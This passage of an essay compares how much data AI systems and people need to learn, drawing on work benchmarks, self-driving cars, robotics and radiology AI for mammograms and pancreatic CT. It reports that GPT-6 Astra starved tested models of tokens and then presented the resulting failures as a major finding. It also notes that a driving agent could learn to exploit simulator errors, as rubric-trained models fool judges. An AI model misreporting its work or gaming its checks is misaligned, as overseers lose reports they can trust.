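The last three results are from November 2026 and come from figures published by Anthropic, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). The best model is still well short of the freelancers, whose work sets the standard. But a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year, across fields with few automatic checks, is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI needs an answer key to make progress. Developers may have bought large amounts of expert data for these fields, in which case the lack of an answer key made progress more expensive but did not prevent it.

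Sample efficiency is also only one possible reason for the remaining failures. Scale Labs found that, of the failed projects in early attempts at the RLI, 45.6 per cent were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent were incomplete and 17.6 per cent had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. Some projects had more than one of these problems. An empty file suggests trouble with the software more than a lack of professional judgement. The Center for AI Safety got better results without further training by having a second agent inspect the work and send it back for revision. Projects that took people longer were not harder for the models.

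Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI tested models on the institute's own work, using the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the rubric items on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. The institute had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try.

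In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title. None met the standard for employees.

### Learning on the job

A new employee who made Epoch's cluttered chart would get comments from a colleague and do better next time. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) studies agents that learn similarly, by working with people on writing and data visualisation. The researchers wrote rubrics based on what people asked for or corrected during these sessions, then used them to check the agents' unaided first attempts for faults.

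Unaided attempts scored highly on rubrics that a language model wrote from the instructions alone, averaging 98.3 per cent for writing and 88.7 per cent for data visualisation. Compared with rubrics that people wrote in advance, those drawn from the sessions caught a similar share of the faults in writing and 17.9 per cent more in visualisation, where people often don't know what they want until they see a chart that lacks it.

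The researchers sorted the lessons in these rubrics into expertise shared across a profession and one person's preferences, and found that the adapted agents had learned both. Learning from corrections could help with the private knowledge that outside experts can't supply, because the people who have it would pass it on while correcting work they needed anyway. One manager's taste in charts is of little use to anyone else, but the shared expertise could help every user of the model, though only if employers let developers learn from their staff's corrections.

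## Driving and robotics

A driving instructor also teaches by correcting mistakes, and most teenagers can drive after 20 to 30 hours of practice. Self-driving cars have had far more practice. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Cars running Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which a person must supervise, had driven 14 billion miles by late August, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026).

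### A fairer count of the miles

A teenager starting driving lessons has already spent about 90,000 waking hours seeing and moving. The table converts miles to hours at an assumed speed of 30 miles an hour.

| Driving | Hours | Ratio to 30 hours of lessons | Ratio to 90,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 9 million | 300,000 | 100 |
| Tesla, supervised | 470 million | 16 million | 5,200 |
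| Each billion simulated miles | 33 million | 1.1 million | 370 |

Counting the teenager's earlier life removes most of the gap. Tesla's remaining gap is within Patel's three to four orders of magnitude, but Waymo's is only two orders of magnitude based on its road miles. Adding the billions of miles Waymo's software has driven in simulation raises its gap to three.

Even these ratios may be too high, because a company's software may have needed fewer miles to learn than the company drove in total. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) studied roughly 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo was already crashing less than people did. Driving those miles takes about 18 times as many hours as a teenager has been awake, though this leaves out simulation and the miles that Waymo drove with a person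 at the wheel. Waymo's cars also drive better than the teenager they are compared with. They crash less than the average driver, while a teenager with 30 hours of practice is a beginner, and beginners crash much more often than average.

But hardly any of the teenager's 90,000 hours were spent driving. If a machine could make as much use of unrelated experience, it would need far fewer miles on the road.

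### Why driving has no simple answer key

A crash is clearly a wrong answer, but crashes are too rare to learn much from. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. At 12,000 miles a year, a driver would have one about every 400 years. By the formula in the first section, finding out whether each mile ended in such a crash provides about five bits of information per million miles.

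Developers can grade more common events, such as hard braking or passing too close to a cyclist, but these are imperfect substitutes. Braking hard is a mistake on an empty road but the right choice when a child runs into the road. A recording also shows only what followed the driver's actual choice, so nobody knows whether another would have been better.

Recordings of good drivers supply an action to copy at every moment, but good drivers rarely get into bad positions. If a network trained to copy them drifts slightly towards the kerb, it sees a view that was rare in its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

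In the worst case, a network that leaves the familiar path never recovers. If it has a small probability ε of leaving at each step, its expected number of mistakes over *T* steps is about

ε*T*²/2

compared with ε*T* if it always recovers at once. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 50 mistakes instead of 0.1. Longer trips make the difference worse.

Copying can also teach the wrong reason for an action. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder calls this causal confusion and describes it in language models that learned by imitation. In a car, a network might learn to brake when a dashboard light is on, because the light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It would predict the recordings well but fail on the road.

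One remedy, called DAgger, is to let the network act, have an expert supply the right action for the situations it reaches, and then train the network on those corrections. A person who takes over from Tesla's software provides a similar correction. These corrections are probably much more useful per mile than ordinary driving, because they show how to recover from mistakes the software actually makes.

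### Practice in simulators

Simulators let software make dangerous mistakes without hurting anyone. Waymo's simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model, and generates camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla trains its software inside a world model made from its customers' video. Developers can take one near miss and vary the weather, the speeds or the moment a cyclist swerves. The simulator registers every collision, so it supplies much of the missing answer key.

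The simulator's answer key is only as reliable as the simulated world. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, the software may learn to cut in. Long practice could then reward it for exploiting the simulator's errors, much as rubric training rewards answers that fool a judge. A simulator that learned from recordings is also likely to be least accurate about rare events, where practice matters most.

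Waymo tested its driving software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Any sober driver who keeps to the speed limit would avoid starting many fatal crashes, so the first result is less impressive than it looks. The second depends on how well the simulation predicts what happens after the software acts differently from the real driver.

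Some failures on real roads involve rules that a person could learn from one sentence. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. US safety regulators found that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026 the regulators opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports another recall, issued after cars drove past closure signs into construction zones on freeways.

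People pass stopped school buses too, but usually because they are impatient or not paying attention. A self-driving car that keeps doing it after a correction has either failed to recognise the situation or failed to apply the rule. Only failing to apply the rule would be a failure to learn from instruction, and the incidents don't show which of the two happened.

### Whether abundant data was enough

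On city streets, Waymo's cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

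The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, gives independent support. It counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and found 68 per cent fewer for Waymo than for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often.

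These results cover a limited kind of driving. The cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities that get little snow. Remote staff can also help the cars in confusing situations. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo's software drives better than an alert person.

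Tesla has about 50 times as many miles but no comparable safety record. Electrek reports that Tesla claims one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. But Tesla counts crashes differently from the national figures it uses for comparison, and a person is in the car to prevent many of them. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the critical newsletter by Motorhead (2026), argues that crashes have lately grown faster than miles, while more of the driving has shifted to cities.

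Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, which Electrek puts at about four times the human rate. That multiple may be too high, because robotaxi companies report minor bumps that people often don't. The fleet has since grown, and Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving.

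Waymo is ahead of Tesla despite having driven far fewer miles, probably because its lidar, detailed maps and narrower choice of roads make the problem easier before any learning starts. Driving is a poor fit for the claim that AI falls short of people without a simple answer key, because Waymo has surpassed the average driver in its cities by using substitutes for a key. However, it needed an enormous amount of engineering and practice to do so.

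### The size of the car's computer

Knoche attributes much of self-driving's need for data to the small computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, which could hold 32 billion parameters at four bits each if no other software used it. A leading language model typically runs on eight data-centre chips with a combined 1,128 gigabytes, about 70 times as much. Knoche estimates that the human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, or about 4,700 for each parameter that would fit in the Tesla.

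Knoche therefore expects each generation of car computer to have a maximum reliability, however much data the network gets. Some small language models are trained on so much data for their size that a model of unlimited size could match them with about 180 times less. If driving networks follow a similar scaling law and are equally small relative to their training data, their size could explain about two orders of magnitude of the gap in sample efficiency between them and people.

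But a small computer limits only the network that drives the car. A company could train a huge network in a data centre on a modest amount of driving, then use it to teach a smaller one, as Kim and colleagues did with language models. The small network would still need many examples, but the large one could generate them. If size were the main reason people need so little practice, this method should greatly reduce the number of real miles needed. Limited onboard memory seems to explain limits on reliability better than it explains how much road data companies collect.

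Byrnes objects more broadly that no known general learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books as well, followed by 30 hours of driving with minimal instruction. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He doesn't accept that the only obstacles are the car's memory or the cost of computing.

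This comparison is much fairer than the one between 30 hours and a company's archive. Its weak point is that it treats nobody having done it as evidence, when training a very large model on 18 years of varied experience would be expensive and risky for a car company. Knoche agrees that some ideas are missing, especially about how to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new places.

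Even the enlarged game-playing program that Knoche thinks could probably learn to drive would get about two years of driving, or 17,500 hours if it drove around the clock. That is a fifth of a teenager's waking life but almost 600 times the 30 hours of lessons. Such a program might learn more efficiently than a person if all waking hours count as experience, and still be unable to turn general experience into a new skill within 30 hours, as Byrnes asks.

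### What robots have to learn from

Robots are closer to the problem Byrnes describes, because they have no equivalent of Tesla's fleet. Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot* that there are roughly 300 trillion tokens of good public text but no comparable stock of robot data. Developers have to make most of their robot data themselves, often by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control. Cameras record the scene while the computer records the robot's joints, and a network then learns to predict the next movement.

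Each hour of this takes a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, so the recordings are poor training data for delicate handling, and Potter understands that only a fraction of them are useful for training. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its first model, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. A child is awake for that many hours in less than two years. By the broad count, this robot model had much less physical experience than a teenager, although a language model has far more text than a person. The robot model's failures at household tasks might reflect a lack of experience as much as inefficient learning.

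Video of people using their hands is easier to collect. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Robots Learn Skills from 20,854 Hours of Human Video* describes a project in which each doubling of the hours of video reduced a model's error at predicting movements by about the same amount. Going from 20,854 hours to a teenager's 90,000 would take just over two more doublings. That is feasible, but a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot can finish a task.

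### Teaching a robot one more task

Further tasks can take little data. In one experiment, four people with hand-held grippers collected enough demonstrations in one afternoon to teach a robot to fold towels and unplug chargers. If the afternoon lasted four hours, that was about eight person-hours per task. Another group used 23 hours of demonstrations to teach robots to pick up objects and to open and close doors and drawers, including in places they had not seen. The group built its models around the points where a robot touches things instead of around verbal instructions, so a well-chosen prior again replaced some of the data. The models beat leading general-purpose robot models. Scale Labs started with five hours of robot demonstrations to study whether human video helps when data is scarce.

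The person in Patel's example, who learns to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, needs about as much practice as these robot models did. But the person can then use the arm for almost any task they already know how to do by hand, while the robot model has learned only to fold towels. The hardware is unlikely to explain this difference, because the same arm and cameras work well enough when a person is in control, though the person also benefits greatly from sixteen or more years of handling things.

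General models are beginning to have some of that background. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without any examples of the task, which Vedder attributes to pretraining on first-person video and teleoperation recordings. This weakens Byrnes's argument a little, since varied experience now carries over to a new physical task, but driving is much harder than these basic tasks.

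Reliability remains a problem, and Vedder doubts that people can keep correcting robots by hand for every new task. He expects developers to copy real scenes into conventional physics simulators, train robots in them with reinforcement learning and transfer the result to real robots. For that to work with towels, the simulator would have to model friction and the way cloth folds accurately, which is much harder than working out whether two cars have collided.

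## Radiology where later tests give the answer: cancer screening

A biopsy can show whether a woman who has had an X-ray has cancer, which no simulator can do. Cancer screening is therefore one of the few parts of radiology with an answer key that doesn't depend entirely on a radiologist's opinion of the scan.

### How a mammogram gets its label

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for one every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. If they suspect cancer, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, which may include a biopsy. A pathologist examines the tissue, and the pathologist's finding becomes the label.

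Clinics there recall only about 2 per cent of women, so nearly all the other labels come from waiting to see whether cancer appears. Some women develop an interval cancer, which is found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Researchers find these cases in a cancer registry and match them to the earlier mammograms. If no cancer appears, they count the woman as healthy.

The answers take years to arrive. Sweden's MASAI trial followed women for two years and allowed another six months for delays in registry data, while *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* used three years of follow-up in Australia. MASAI took its last mammograms in December 2022 and published its result on interval cancers in January 2026.

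Each of these labels also carries little information. In MASAI, screening and follow-up found about 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women whose mammograms radiologists read without AI. By the formula in the first section, each woman's outcome carries about 0.06 bits. Developers can raise that figure by collecting extra mammograms that show cancer. If one in twenty does, each label carries about 0.29 bits.

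### What the labels miss

Interval cancers make up around 30 per cent of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow quickly and were not there at the time of the mammogram, some were visible but the reader missed them, and others don't show up on mammograms. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 and none in the other 82. If one of those 82 mammograms is labelled "cancer", the label is correct for the woman, but the image may contain no evidence of the disease. A network trained on that image may learn a faint sign that people overlook, or it may memorise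 a detail unrelated to the cancer.

The opposite error is harder to detect. Doctors don't biopsy a breast that looks normal, so if every reader overlooks a slow-growing cancer, the mammogram stays labeled "healthy" until someone finds the cancer. The ScreenTrustMRI trial offered MRI scans to women whose mammograms looked clear but whom an AI system rated as high risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that failures of early detection were less than a fifth as common among those who had the MRI. So some "healthy" labels must belong to women with cancers that a more sensitive test could have found, and a model trained on those labels learns to classify such cancers as normal.

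### More than a career's worth of mammograms

MASAI used Transpara, a commercial system made by ScreenPoint Medical. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports that Transpara's developers trained version 1.7 on over 200,000 mammograms, including more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. The collection also included mammograms that readers had wrongly passed as clear.

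Other published counts are larger. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* gives over a million images for version 1.6, more than 20,000 of them with cancer. This may be much the same collection, counted by image instead of by examination. An examination usually has four images, two of each breast, so 200,000 examinations would contain 800,000 images, and 10,000 cancers would appear in about 20,000 of them.

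A radiologist can start with far fewer examples. US rules require a doctor to read at least 240 mammograms under supervision before reading them independently. Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 11 read over 5,000 mammograms a year, and 14 had more than five years' experience. The cancer counts in the table are estimates based on the rate of 6.7 per 1,000.

| Reader | Mammograms | Cancers among them |
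|---|---|---|
| US doctor, minimum supervised reading | 240 | 1 or 2 |
| Radiologist after five years at 5,000 a year | 25,000 | 170 |
| Radiologist after thirty years at 5,000 a year | 150,000 | 1,000 |
| Transpara 1.7 | over 200,000 | over 10,000 |

Teaching collections contain a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does, so a trainee will probably have seen more than one or two. The 240 is also only the minimum required to practise, and it comes after years of medical training.

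Transpara trained on about eight times as many mammograms as a reader with five years' experience has seen, and about 60 times as many cancers. Both ratios are small compared with the 75,000 for language, though developers usually train on the same images many times. Hospitals can pool 10,000 cancers in an archive, but one radiologist would need 400 years to find that many in ordinary screening, reading 2 million examinations at the usual rate of about 5 cancers per 1,000 women.

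### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but they saw the software's marks on suspicious spots only after finishing their own reading.

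Gommers, Hernström and colleagues later reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines the two sets of results.

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
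| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but this result is less certain, because the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. That was enough to meet the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20 per cent higher with AI.

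The answer key also depends on how the scans are read. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than ordinary screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers later (about 82, against 93). The key therefore lists about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the ordinary group, although random assignment should have put similar numbers in both. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest would be cancers that, without AI, would have surfaced only after the follow-up ended, or would never have made the woman ill. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in-situ cancers, which are among the least likely to be dangerous, but among invasive cancers the largest increase was in the lowest grade. If the ordinary group also had 420 cancers, its readers found only 62 per cent of them at screening, rather than 74 per cent.

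MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, and a radiologist still read every examination. Transpara, the AI software, gave 7.2 per cent of examinations its top score of 10, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1 per cent of the women screened with AI. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the number of recalls. The trial also can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the choice of one reader or two. Part of the gain may come from human learning. The increase in cancers found was about 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women and 29 per cent in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the AI.

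All the women were in southwest Sweden, and the trial used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine. England launched a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### AI reading by itself

Lehnen and colleagues come closer to testing AI alone. They had Transpara read the mammograms of 15,356 German women separately from the two radiologists. The software flagged 102 of the 115 cancers, the average radiologist flagged 88, and the two radiologists together found 105. But it also sent 1,223 women's examinations for discussion, compared with 887 for the average radiologist, so part of its advantage came from flagging more examinations.

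The answer key in this study was incomplete, because it contained only cancers that Transpara or a radiologist had flagged. The combined sensitivity of all three readers was therefore 100 per cent by definition, and each reader's measured sensitivity is higher than it would be after two years of follow-up. The software missed 13 cancers, including four of the 12 that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The average radiologist missed two of those 12, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

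A study of Norwegian screening, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, did count interval cancers. It measured AUC, the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen woman with cancer above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Transpara 2.1 reached 0.928. Two other commercial systems had reached 0.928 and 0.921 on Norwegian data, and a model trained on Norway's own mammograms 0.925.

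The researchers suggest that AI alone may be nearing the limit of its performance. The newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent for version 1.7, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes another Norwegian study, which used three-dimensional mammography. The AUC was 0.93, and giving the AI a woman's earlier scans made no significant difference.

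Systems with different training data therefore perform about equally well. A likely reason is that many interval cancers leave no trace in the image, in which case neither more data nor a better learner would help much. The systems could also share a weakness, because all of them learned from labels that miss some cancers.

### Pancreatic cancer on scans without dye

AI reads mammograms somewhat better than radiologists, who already read them well. Pancreatic cancer is a harder test of what AI can learn from an answer key. Doctors usually look for it on CT scans taken after an injection of contrast dye, which makes a tumour stand out. Hospitals take many CT scans without dye, for example to check the lungs, but early pancreatic tumours are almost invisible on these scans.

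DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, built a model called DAMO PANDA to find them anyway. 陈 (2026) recounts in *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图*, a history of the academy's medical AI, that the engineers began with a model for scans with dye. When they tried it on the same patients' scans without dye, it did only slightly worse, so the plain scans had to contain more information than doctors could see.

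To train a model for plain scans, the team needed to show it where the tumours were, and radiologists couldn't reliably mark what they couldn't see. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, explain how they solved this:

1. Surgery and a pathologist's report established which patients had a tumour and of what type. Two years of follow-up established which of the others were healthy.
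2. An experienced radiologist outlined each tumour on the patient's scan with dye.
3. Software lined up that scan with the same patient's plain scan and copied the outline across.
4. The network trained on the plain scan, with the copied outline and the pathologist's diagnosis as its labels.

The training set had 3,208 patients, 1,431 of whom had the common and deadly form of pancreatic cancer. One Shanghai hospital had treated all of them in under six years. The collection is large for one disease but still within the experience of a single hospital department.

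Cao and colleagues compared PANDA with 33 radiologists on plain scans of 291 other patients. PANDA identified 92.6 per cent of the cancers, 34 percentage points more than the average radiologist, and had higher specificity. Its sensitivity was also 13 points higher than that of 15 pancreas specialists who read the scans with dye. More than a third of the 291 patients had cancer, a far higher share than in screening, but PANDA also did well on 5,337 patients from nine other hospitals in mainland China, Taiwan and the Czech Republic. In PANORAMA, a separate international study, AI also outperformed radiologists at finding pancreatic cancer on standard CT scans (Karolinska Institutet, 2025).

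Screening healthy people for pancreatic cancer requires a test with very few false alarms, because only about 13 in 100,000 adults have the disease. Among those 100,000, a test with 99 per cent specificity would wrongly alarm about 1,000 people, and one with 99.9 per cent would wrongly alarm about 100. Cao and colleagues estimate that their model, PANDA, would find 11 of the 13 cancers, so at 99.9 per cent specificity about one alarm in ten would be real. They reached that specificity partly by retraining the model on its false alarms, which reduced their number by more than 80 per cent. In records of 20,530 hospital patients, the model found 31 growths or other abnormalities that doctors had initially missed, five of them cancers.

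A hospital in Ningbo now runs PANDA on scans that doctors order for other reasons. By August 2026 it had checked over 240,000 scans and found 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early, according to *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026). An earlier count, in The Decoder's *AI tool catches pancreatic cancer in routine scans before symptoms appear*, was about two dozen cancers in 180,000 scans. The extra scans can hardly explain so many more cancers, so the two counts may rest on different definitions of a discovery.

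### How a model can do better than its teachers

A network trained to predict labels learns, at best, to estimate

P(label | image)

the probability of a label given the image. If the label is a radiologist's opinion, a perfect network can only predict what a radiologist would say. It may beat a single radiologist, because it averages out individual slips, but it will share any blind spot that they all have. If the label comes from surgery, the network estimates the probability of cancer itself. Training corrects it whenever it misses a tumour, whether or not a person could have seen that tumour on the scan.

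PANDA flagged 75 per cent of the patients with pancreatic cancer on chest scans that did not reach the tumour, helped by signs such as a widened pancreatic duct. 陈 describes a 75-year-old woman who had a CT scan to check her lungs. Her tumour was outside the scanned area, but PANDA flagged her widened duct, and surgery found an invasive cancer one millimetre across.

A cancer diagnosis can also supply labels for the scans the patient had in earlier years. In *Routine CT scans show steeper fat loss years before pancreatic cancer diagnosis*, Soundappan (2026) reports on a model that flags pancreatic cancer on scans taken years before diagnosis, with two to three times the sensitivity of expert radiologists.

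None of this shows that PANDA learns more efficiently than a person. Cao and colleagues point out that radiologists aren't systematically trained to find these tumours on plain scans, and that PANDA learned from information the plain scans didn't show them. They also think that networks detect slight differences in grey better than human eyes do. A fairer test would be to give radiologists a few hundred of the same paired scans, with the outlines, and then measure how well they read new plain scans without help.

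### One disease at a time

In radiology, AI performs very well where the answer key is large and comes from something other than the opinion of the person reading the scan. PANDA's results suggest that the size of the key matters. The model sorts abnormalities into eight types, and it had 1,431 training cases of the most common type but only 37 of the rarest. It classified the type correctly for 79.6 per cent of patients at its home hospital. When each type counts equally, accuracy falls to 60.7 per cent there and 52.6 per cent at other hospitals. Scarce data is probably part of the reason, but rare tumours may also be harder to tell apart. The model's overall accuracy was about the same as that of radiology reports based on scans with dye.

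An answer key for one disease is little help with another. DAMO Academy has also built models for cancers of the stomach, bowel and oesophagus. For the oesophagus, doctors again could not mark early tumours on plain scans. 申 describes in *不插管的食管癌筛查，达摩院从一张肺部CT开始* how the team located each tumour from endoscopic surgery and pathology reports, had two doctors outline it on a scan with dye, and copied the outline to the plain scan. The method carried over from PANDA, but the team still had to collect data from new patients and create new labels.

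陈 says it took two to three years to get from an early version of PANDA to one good enough for screening. Another team spent two years on a model for tears in the wall of the aorta, the body's largest artery. In 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), one of the academy's engineers says that every new disease requires finding cases, labelling them, training a model and validating it, which takes two to three years at best. He wonders whether they could finish in a lifetime. At that rate, one team would need roughly 300 to 440 years to build separate models for the 146 abdominal conditions covered by the academy's later model, DAMO RADAR.

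A trainee radiologist learns to recognise hundreds of conditions in four or five years, some from only a few examples. Better sample efficiency would help developers of AI models, especially with diseases too rare to fill a training set. But it would not remove all of the delay, because however few scans a screening model learns from, its developer still has to test it on many thousands of patients, at several hospitals and over years of follow-up, to show that it raises one false alarm per thousand people.

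## Radiology where the written report is the only label

PANDA's training scans were labeled using surgery and pathology results, but most scans never get that kind of label. A patient with stomach pain has a CT scan, a radiologist dictates a report, and another doctor decides on the treatment. Unless something goes wrong, nobody finds out whether the radiologist was right about, say, the liver, so the report remains the scan's only label.

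Hospitals have kept millions of these reports, and a language model can turn them into labels without a doctor's help. Developers then don't have to spend years labelling each new disease, as DAMO Academy's engineers did. But a report records only what one doctor noticed and thought worth writing down.

### Why a report is a poor answer key

Radiologists often disagree about a scan. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026), three radiologists sorted mammograms into five standard categories. On ordinary mammograms, they chose the right category 57 to 67 per cent of the time. When they only had to decide whether the woman needed a biopsy, they were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time. So a label that records a degree of suspicion depends a lot on which radiologist read the scan.

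Reports also leave things out. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* points out that many radiologists record only the key findings, so a finding missing from the report may be absent from the patient or just not worth mentioning. Suppose radiologists leave out a share *m* of all kidney cysts. A network that trains on their reports learns

P(mentioned | scan) = (1 − *m*) × P(present | scan)

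If radiologists leave a cyst out of the report with probability *m* = 0.3, the network gives an obvious cyst a probability of 0.7. This does little harm if *m* is the same for every patient, because patients with cysts still score higher than those without. But a radiologist who has a tumour to describe is more likely to skip a harmless cyst, so *m* depends on what else is in the scan. The network then learns what radiologists choose to report, which can differ from what is in the body.

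A report may also contain information that isn't in the image. *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding* (Shui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that radiologists can consult the patient's history as they write. A doctor who knows about an earlier operation may recognise a scar that would otherwise look like a tumour, but the network has to learn the same answer from the scan alone.

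Training on many radiologists' reports averages out their individual mistakes, but it can make shared blind spots worse. Suppose 70 per cent of radiologists would notice a type of faint lesion. After enough examples, the network gives such lesions a probability of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all of them, while a single radiologist misses three in ten. But if only 40 per cent would notice them, the network gives them 0.4 and never flags them.

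Testing has the same weakness. If the reference answers come from reports, a model loses marks for finding something the radiologist missed.

### General-purpose models on hard cases

Testing chatbots that accept images is the simplest way to measure how well AI reads scans without special training. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected difficult cases from several institutions. Two experienced radiologists chose 50 images, each with one clear diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone. Every reader gave a single diagnosis, which earned one point if exactly right and half a point if partly right.

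In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues repeated the test with Google's new model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Four certified radiologists | 83% |
| Four trainees | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version | 51% |
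| Gemini 3.0 Pro, high reasoning setting, average of three runs | 57% |

The trainees' overall score of 45 per cent may be too low. The first study also lists their scores by type of scan, which were 57 per cent on CT, 58 on MRI and 53 on X-rays. Those average 56 per cent over the 50 cases, which is inconsistent with 45. If 56 is right, Gemini 3.0 Pro was about level with the trainees rather than clearly ahead. Either way, Gemini 3.0 Pro had nearly doubled GPT-5's score in about three months.

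In one case, GPT-5 failed to find the appendix and went back and forth between two other bowel problems. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described its swollen wall and correctly diagnosed appendicitis. GPT-5 can surely describe appendicitis, so its error seems to have come from failing to recognize it in the image.

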